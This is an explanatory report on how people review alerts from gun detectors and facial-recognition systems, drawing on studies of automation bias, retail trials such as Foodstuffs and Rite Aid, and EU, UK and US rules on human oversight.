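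In Baltimore County, fewer than one in 100 of the gun alerts that reached the school district needed the police, which is about as rare as the tools in the hardest version of Wolfe's test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who were searching for rare letters. The students missed 32 per cent of the letters. They never looked at about 18 per cent, and they looked straight at the other 14 per cent without recognising them. A detector makes the job easier by drawing a box round a possible gun, but the box can prevent only the mistakes that happen because staff never look at the object.

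### Ignoring alerts and believing them

Frequent false alerts give people a further reason to dismiss a real one. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. If guards responded the same way to alerts that are true 1 per cent of the time, they would ignore nearly all of them, including nearly all the real ones.

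The students had no good way to check which alarms were true, but air traffic controllers can see the aircraft on their screens. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 collision warnings from real operations, 45 per cent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored the true ones or reacted more slowly. The cry-wolf effect should therefore be weaker when an alert comes with a clear picture than when it is only a siren.

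Automation bias has the opposite effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the system's suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
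|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The more experienced doctors did better, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the system was wrong. A shop assistant with an hour's training is unlikely to be better than they were at rejecting a wrong suggestion.

Wrong labels also make people less accurate at comparing faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of photographs already labelled as the same person or as two different people. In all three experiments, accuracy fell when the label was wrong. Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult in any case. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, by White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), people checking lists of likely matches from a passport database made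 mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Practice alone does not seem to be enough, though intensive training and selection may be.

A reviewer's tendency to wrongly dismiss or wrongly accept alerts probably depends on how often the machine has been right lately and on which mistake would bring more blame. A nurse who has answered hundreds of harmless bathroom alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, while a shop worker whose last few alerts showed real shoplifters has reason to trust the next one. Staff in two buildings could therefore make opposite mistakes with the same detector.

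### Two checks in New Zealand supermarkets

From February to September 2024, Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery group, tried facial recognition in 25 supermarkets. The software compared each customer's face with the store's own watchlist of people who had caused serious trouble there. When it reported a match, two trained employees had to confirm the match before anyone approached the customer.

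The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, monitored the trial. Its *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reported 225,972,004 face scans, many of them of the same people, and 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts as matches, leaving 31 per cent unconfirmed. The average store had only about one alert every three days, so checking each one twice took very little work.

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs hired to evaluate the trial, found that staff had approached nine misidentified people and asked two of them to leave. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* adds that about half of the alerts led to an approach. On these figures, about 1 per cent of approaches were to the wrong person. The company's claim that it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time" is fair as a description of the approaches, but it overstates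 the software's accuracy.

There may have been more than nine misidentifications. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one, along with four cases in which staff had established who a customer was by talking to them. The Commissioner's full report later estimated up to 13 cases in which staff skipped the double check or found afterwards that they had the wrong person. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that the Commissioner also listed 104 cases in which the store's notes did not make clear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both. Sagen, who opposes the technology, counts all 117 as failures of the check, which is too harsh because many may have been correct matches that were badly recorded. But if all 117 had been approaches to the wrong person, the error rate would have been about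 13 per cent instead of 1. Better notes would have settled the question with almost no extra effort.

Scarlatti attributed all nine misidentifications to the human process. But unless staff approached someone other than the customer the software had flagged, the software must have misidentified the customer first.

The benefits were moderate and uncertain. Scarlatti estimated that the system had reduced serious harmful behaviour, such as assaults and abuse, by 16 per cent, or about 100 incidents. It credited roughly half of this to staff stepping in early and the rest to offenders staying away. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the reduction at 13 per cent for the period up to July 2026. Foodstuffs had planned to compare these stores with others that lacked the technology, but Sagen points out that the other stores gradually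 stopped sending regular data. The evaluators had to rely mainly on changes over time, which other events could also explain.

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial complied with privacy law but wanted human checks to continue, because the software had not been trained on New Zealand faces and might make more mistakes with Māori and Pacific people. Human checks may do little to correct this, because people are generally worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they know less well, so reviewers could share the software's bias. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that Webster also expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects both the matches and what staff do about them, which would at least reveal any such bias.

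During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the score needed for an alert from 90 to 92.5 per cent after false matches harmed two people, according to MinterEllison's *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). Foodstuffs has since raised the score to 93 per cent. Like the 90 per cent score at Kenwood, these scores are not the chance that an alert is right. Staff confirmed only 69 per cent of the trial's alerts, though every alert had scored at least 90 per cent.

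### Rite Aid's untrained reviewers

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 with far weaker checks. In a lawsuit filed in December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged that Rite Aid had sent alerts to employees' phones with two pictures and an instruction, most often to approach the person and ask them to leave. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match, but the alerts generally left out the software's confidence score. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, which mostly covered using the app and did not cover comparing faces.

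The mistakes were sometimes obvious. Employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after an alert matched her with a picture that they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. A second reviewer who compared the two pictures properly would surely have prevented the first incident.

Employees were also supposed to call out the name on the watchlist before asking anyone to leave. By July 2020, however, most entries had no name, and employees recorded asking someone to leave over a nameless entry thousands of times. When the instructions with an alert were only to watch a customer or offer help, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than watching. The software could only alert employees, but that limit meant little in these shops because employees often went further than their instructions.

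Rite Aid could not have known how often its facial recognition alerts were wrong, because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of them between December 2019 and July 2020. Even so, employees logged thousands of false matches in those months. The company told reporters that the technology had been a pilot in a limited number of stores and that the pilot had ended years earlier, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations in the FTC's complaint.

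The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, the company must also delete the pictures and any software developed from them. If it later uses a similar system, it must tell people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them because of a match, and it must answer their complaints in writing. These rules would help a wrongly accused customer correct the record, but only after they had been embarrassed in the shop.

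Even a correct match can lead staff to the wrong person. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how employees at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London made Warren Rajah leave after an alert about another customer. One of them looked back and forth between a phone and his face before nodding to the others. Sainsbury's said the technology was not at fault. SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reports that the chain plans to have the system in up to 200 shops by the end of 2026, up from just over 55 in July. Staff in those shops will need to check that the person in front of them is the one in the alert, as well as whether two pictures match.

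### Why two reviewers are not two independent checks

Suppose that two reviewers each wrongly accept 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of false matches will be accepted by both, so the second reviewer would remove nine tenths of the errors left by the first.

But both reviewers see the same two pictures and the same message saying the software has found a match. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 false matches show someone who looks very like the person on the watchlist, and each reviewer accepts 82 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the other 900. Each reviewer still accepts 10 per cent of all the false matches.

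| Who must agree | Look-alikes accepted (of 100) | Other false matches accepted (of 900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Two reviewers who see the same alert | 67 | Fewer than 1 | About 68 |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated | – | – | 10 |

The second reviewer now removes only about a third of the errors, and even fewer if they know that the first said yes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer or miss a problem it failed to report. Training that warned people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported problems.

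A second reviewer is more useful if they see different evidence from the first. In a shop, one employee could compare the pictures while another looked at the customer, without either knowing the other's answer. The software could also show the watchlist picture among several similar faces, and the reviewer would say which, if any, is the customer. If the reviewer picked one of the other faces, the resemblance would be too weak to act on.

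Requiring two people to agree also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer recognises 90 per cent of them, two independent reviewers will both accept only 81 per cent. A supermarket can tolerate missing a few known shoplifters, but a school looking for guns may prefer to let either reviewer pass an alert on. That would catch 99 per cent of the real guns flagged but let through more mistakes like the clarinet in Oviedo.

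Experiments on searching in pairs have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt in which two people searched together and still missed rare targets, while Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher helped and another in which a second searcher did not. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, mixing test images in with the real ones did no better than having two people screen each scan. A building that can already run two independent checks may therefore gain little by adding test images.

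### Test images, reasons and time

Most buildings cannot pay two people to check everything. Airports use a cheaper method, *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately displays a message that it was a test. Managers use the scores to decide who needs more training.

The tests may also help screeners find real threats. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter that appeared in 10 per cent of 250 pictures. Adding 50 test pictures, either spread out or in a block, raised the share of real targets they found without raising their false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, that share rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. The students seem to have improved because the tests made targets feel more common. Caruso and colleagues found that telling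 people after every decision whether they were right made them even readier to answer that nothing was there, so such feedback is not a substitute for the tests.

The tests have to resemble the real danger. In another of the experiments, 160 students looked for two letters, and those whose tests included only one got no better at finding the other. Testing a school's reviewers only with rifles might not make them any better at spotting a small pistol. To match the proportions of the first experiment, Baltimore County's central office would need about four test alerts a week among its 19 or so real ones. The software would have to reveal each test as soon as the reviewer answered, before anyone could forward it to the police. The tests should also include harmless objects that look like guns, because otherwise a reviewer who approved every alert would get a perfect score.

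Showing the machine's reason helps less reliably. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A picture with the suspected gun outlined is different because the reviewer can check it directly, which isn't possible with a statement that the software is 90 per cent confident.

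It may be better to hide the machine's answer at first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to either decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away, but they liked the system less. A gun-detection company could show its reviewers each flagged picture without a label, mixed in with ordinary pictures, and ask what the person is holding.

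Extra time does not help much by itself. Becker and colleagues note that people who were forced to wait before answering still missed rare targets. Time is useful when the reviewer can use it to learn something new, for example by watching the next few seconds of video or phoning the front desk. A supermarket can usually allow several minutes for this, because a suspected shoplifter is likely to stay and shop.

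Limiting how many alerts a reviewer receives per hour helps them stay attentive, but the limit can fail in an emergency, because a real fight or fire may set off many alerts at once. If the limit is 20 an hour and 50 arrive, someone else has to take the other 30. Raising the detector's threshold would also reduce the load and should make reviewers less inclined to dismiss the alerts that remain, but the detector would miss more events.

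The Rite Aid complaint suggests a more precise limit. One picture that employees in the Bronx added in May 2020 led to more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 per cent of the chain's total. Over 99 per cent of those alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles, across the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of the alerts, and all of those were bad matches. A rule that suspended any picture after five bad matches could have stopped most of these alerts without making the software less sensitive to anyone else. Foodstuffs now reviews its watchlists every three months for pictures that cause too many false matches, which would have been too slow for the Bronx picture.

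### What guards do besides checking

Before it had facial recognition, Foodstuffs relied on guards to remember previous offenders, but the guards forgot faces, changed shifts and left the company. Software is better at remembering faces, and a guard who no longer has to memorise hundreds of them has more time for other work.

Much of the rest involves talking to people. In the four cases that Foodstuffs reported early on, staff learned from a conversation what the cameras had not established. These conversations can also go badly. In its comments on the trial, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner pointed out that staff still have to approach suspected thieves, some of whom react violently, and that technology won't change this. A guard who opens with "Can I help you find anything?" can learn a good deal without accusing anyone, and an innocent customer may never know that there was an alert.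 The employees who confronted Rajah treated the match as settled before they spoke to him, and so gave up that chance.

Staff who go and look can also find evidence that a picture wouldn't show, however long they studied it. The officer in Oviedo could see the whole clarinet, and a nurse who enters a bedroom can tell whether a motionless patient is asleep. If alerts keep a guard at a screen all day, the guard sees less in person. Becker and colleagues found that people looked first at whatever resembled the targets they had seen most often in the tests. A guard who spends every shift judging possible guns may similarly be slower to notice a lost child, a blocked fire exit or a customer who is about to faint. Employers could set aside some time for guards to walk round without a list of things to find.

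Shoppers seem to value this too. According to Sagen, most people in a Foodstuffs survey preferred, in principle, more security staff to facial recognition. In a national survey that the company cites, 79 per cent accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1 per cent. The two results are consistent, because people can accept facial recognition and still prefer more guards.

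## What the law requires of the person in charge

Foodstuffs chose to have two employees confirm each face match before anyone approached a customer. From December 2027, EU law will require a similar check for many facial-recognition systems. It will not require such a check for most gun-detection cameras, although a false gun alert can bring armed police.

The rules are easiest to understand through three examples: a school camera that detects guns without identifying anyone, a shop camera that compares customers' faces with a watchlist, and a system that locks a building's doors when a camera detects a gun.

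### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, such as identifying people at a distance, or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of both. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

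The Commission says the Act's list of high-risk police uses doesn't cover software that detects weapons or gunshots, because the listed uses mostly involve assessing particular people. The Act's entries on education don't cover gun detectors either, but they do cover software that looks for cheating in exams. A school's exam monitor could therefore be high-risk while its gun detector, which can summon armed police, is not.

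A gun detector can still count as high-risk under the entry on emergency dispatch. In the Commission's view, software that reports an emergency falls under this entry only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. The entry probably covers a detector that sends police automatically, but probably not one that sends a picture to the school's security office. Software that only recommends a response may also be covered, since the Commission counts a wildfire system as high-risk if it clearly recommends where to send crews, even though staff make the decision.

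Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list, because the reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. But the maker defines that purpose in its instructions and sales material, so a maker that writes "alerts staff" instead of "dispatches police" may avoid the high-risk rules. France's 2023 law on camera software for the Paris Olympics was more direct and barred the software from making decisions about individuals by itself.

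The shop's watchlist is the clearest case. Annex III covers *remote biometric identification*, which means comparing people's faces, voices or other physical traits with a database to identify them without their active involvement. A camera on a shop's ceiling does this to everyone who walks past, and a notice doesn't make customers active participants. But according to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a stadium that checks faces against a blacklist at its gate falls outside the category, because visitors have to step in front of the camera. A shop could perhaps avoid the rules by making every customer stop and face a camera, but customers would then have less protection despite the added inconvenience.

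Police face tighter restrictions when using the same technology. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may not identify people remotely in public places in real time, except for certain purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing an imminent threat to life.

Door locks are harder to classify. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but only in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission would also limit this entry to operators that a government has formally identified as critical. Under this entry, AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre can therefore be high-risk, while the same software in a school is not.

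The locks might instead qualify as a safety component of a product. Software that shuts out a gunman is plainly meant to protect people, but it must also be part of a product that falls under one of the listed EU laws and needs independent assessment. The European Commission mentions smart door locks among the few home devices whose AI might count as a safety component. Its examples also include AI that controls when lift doors close, so the Chinese e-bike detectors would probably be high-risk in Europe. If a powered door counts as machinery, most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly, because amendments in 2026 left such products mainly to separate machinery rules.

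| System | High-risk in the EU? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that detects guns | Usually not | The maker intends it to decide when or where to send police |
| Face watchlist on ceiling cameras | Yes | Customers have to present their faces to the camera |
| Doors that lock on a gun alert | Unclear | The lock belongs to a product that needs independent assessment |

### When the duties begin

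None of the duties for high-risk systems applied in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of a package known as the digital omnibus, moved this to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The EU blamed delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities.

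A watchlist system already in use before December 2027 will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a shop that installs one before then may never have to meet the new rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in their work, even the gun camera, must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. This duty used to require a sufficient level of literacy, but the omnibus weakened it, and employers now don't have to guarantee any particular level.

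### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, and to stop the system in a safe state.

These requirements would be hard to apply to a door-locking system, because doors may need to be unlocked in a fire but locked during an attack. They also would not have prevented the police response at Kenwood High School, even though the reviewers there reversed the result.

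Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although warnings about it were only a partial remedy in the flight-simulator experiment.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls *deployers*. A deployer, such as a school or shop, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them.

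Rite Aid's brief training probably wouldn't meet this standard. The logs would fix only part of its record-keeping problem, because for remote facial recognition they must show who checked a match but don't have to show whether the match was correct.

The shop's watchlist is also subject to a stricter check. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule covers any action, presumably even asking a customer to leave. Mishcon de Reya notes that the checkers may work for the same organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator.

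The word "separately" should rule out a second employee who agrees with the first one's answer without checking it. But the article does not require the two to see different evidence, so they may still make the same mistakes.

EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. A supermarket might therefore need two people to agree before turning a customer away, while police might need only one before stopping the same person in the street. Police may have less time to act, but a mistaken arrest does more harm than wrongly asking a customer to leave.

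### Alerts and solely automated decisions

Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

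An alert that asks a guard to look at a screen is not normally an automated decision, because the guard decides what happens next. But European regulators have said that the person must have real authority to change the outcome and must actually consider the case. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it.

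By the same reasoning, a gun alert could itself count as the decision if reviewers forwarded nearly every alert and police nearly always came. Omnilert's staff rejected most of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County, which suggests they were making real decisions, even if some were bad.

A watchlist system that kept a shop's doors shut whenever it found a match would fit Article 22 better, if being refused entry affected the customer seriously enough. The GDPR also gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. Locking every door in a school fits less well, because it is not clearly a decision about any one person.

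The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of this rule from February 2026. The old rule allowed significant decisions without human involvement only under the three exceptions. The new one generally allows them if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including the biometric data behind a face match. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a guard who approves every alert without looking would not count as meaningfully involved.

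It is therefore now easier for a British school to let a gun detector call the police by itself, because a picture of an object in someone's hand is not normally biometric data. The safeguards would mostly help afterwards, since a student can hardly contest an alert while being handcuffed.

### Lockdown plans in British venues

The Manchester Arena attack led to the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, often called Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, one of the victims. The Act covers places such as shops and restaurants where at least 200 people may be present from time to time, according to ProtectUK, the official counter-terrorism advice service. Stricter duties generally start at 800 people.

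The Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* requires the person responsible for the premises to have, as far as is reasonably practicable, procedures for evacuation, "invacuation" (bringing people inside or to a safer part of the building), lockdown and communication. Venues in the stricter tier must also take measures, including monitoring, to make an attack less likely or less harmful (ProtectUK, 2025).

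The main duties have not started. The Home Office said in its statutory guidance, updated in May 2026, that it would announce the start date later. The government had promised at least two years from April 2025 to prepare, so the duties are unlikely to begin before April 2027.

The Act does not require venues to buy detectors or prohibit doors that lock automatically. Staff must follow the procedures when they suspect that an attack is happening or about to happen, and an alert could give them reason to suspect one. They would still have to choose the right procedure for the attacker's location. A written plan is also not enough, since staff at Manchester had one and did not carry it through.

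### American rules on claims and inspections

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and regulators have mostly acted against misleading advertising. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells walk-through weapons scanners, of making false claims about how well they detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. According to the complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at school.

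Evolv settled under an order that bars it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The order set no minimum accuracy, so a company that promised less could sell an equally poor scanner without breaking the rule against unsupported claims.

New York State, like the EU, has focused its rules on systems that identify people. Its education department banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, but the ban does not cover cameras that only detect guns.

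In New York City, nobody has to inspect the AI software that controls private buildings. *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems the Same*, an opinion article by master's student Mary Michaels, proposes that the city treat this software as it treats fire equipment. The proposal, which is not a bill, calls for an independent review before anyone moves in, a new test at least every two years and human approval for riskier actions. Inspectors would check what happens when a sensor gives false readings, the software misclassifies something or the cloud connection fails.

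Michaels is right that a single inspection is not enough for software, because a remote update can change an alarm threshold overnight. But fire inspectors have established tests for smoke detectors, and they would need similar tests for gun detectors. Michaels wants to base these reviews on cybersecurity standards, which could help keep an intruder out of the door controls but would not show how often a detector misidentifies a clarinet as a rifle.

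### Whether oversight rules shift the blame

Many of these rules assume that a competent person can catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, challenged this assumption in 2022 after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms.

Green starts from the claim that policies requiring human oversight let governments use flawed tools as long as a person can overrule them. This is only partly true of the AI Act, which will also require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy. The claim better describes gun detectors outside the high-risk category, whose makers offer human review as the main protection against false alerts.

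Green then argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. The example of the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions supports this, but the officials at Kenwood rejected a false alert. Some of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which an official cannot check at the time. A reviewer can at least look at the object in the picture, though this did not help in Oviedo.

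If both claims are true, a flawed tool will seem safer than it is because someone is officially in charge. Green then argues that this person takes the blame when the tool fails, while the vendor and the institution escape it. Foodstuffs' evaluators attributed all nine misidentifications to the human process, and a legal group wanted the Kenwood principal dismissed if warranted. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns of a similar legal risk, since it will matter how closely the person in charge followed the instructions if a system causes harm.

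But abolishing the duty to oversee a detector would leave it on the wall, and its false alerts could go straight to the police. In the invented school, even an imperfect reviewer reduced the total harm about twentyfold. This is a good reason to keep reviewers, but it doesn't rule out Green's alternative, which is to make institutions justify a tool before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit their case to democratic review.

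A school could gather some of that evidence by sending its reviewers test alerts. Article 14 requires makers to give overseers the means to catch mistakes, but it does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch them.

### Accuracy, missed events and cancelled alerts

When the high-risk rules begin, the maker of the shop's watchlist system will have to state its accuracy in the instructions. The maker of a typical gun camera will have no such duty under the Act, so a school that wants proof will have to demand it in the contract. Even with a declared accuracy figure, a particular school could not tell what precision to expect.

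Makers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead to death or serious injury. The maker of software that dispatches police would probably have to report a missed gun if someone died as a result, but probably not if a caretaker found the gun in a locker the next day. If a gun camera is outside the high-risk category, the Act doesn't require its maker to report either case. There may therefore never be a public record of missed guns that harm nobody.

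Liability is especially uncertain when reviewers cancel an alert but the police still come. New EU product liability rules, which cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for harm from defects, even without negligence. A cancellation notice that disappears when someone enlarges the picture might count as a defect. But the rules cover only physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, so they might not help a student who was handcuffed and badly frightened. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

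In the Kenwood lawsuit, the company, the school district and the police can each blame someone else. A contract could prevent some of this confusion by naming who must tell the police about a cancellation and who pays if nobody does.
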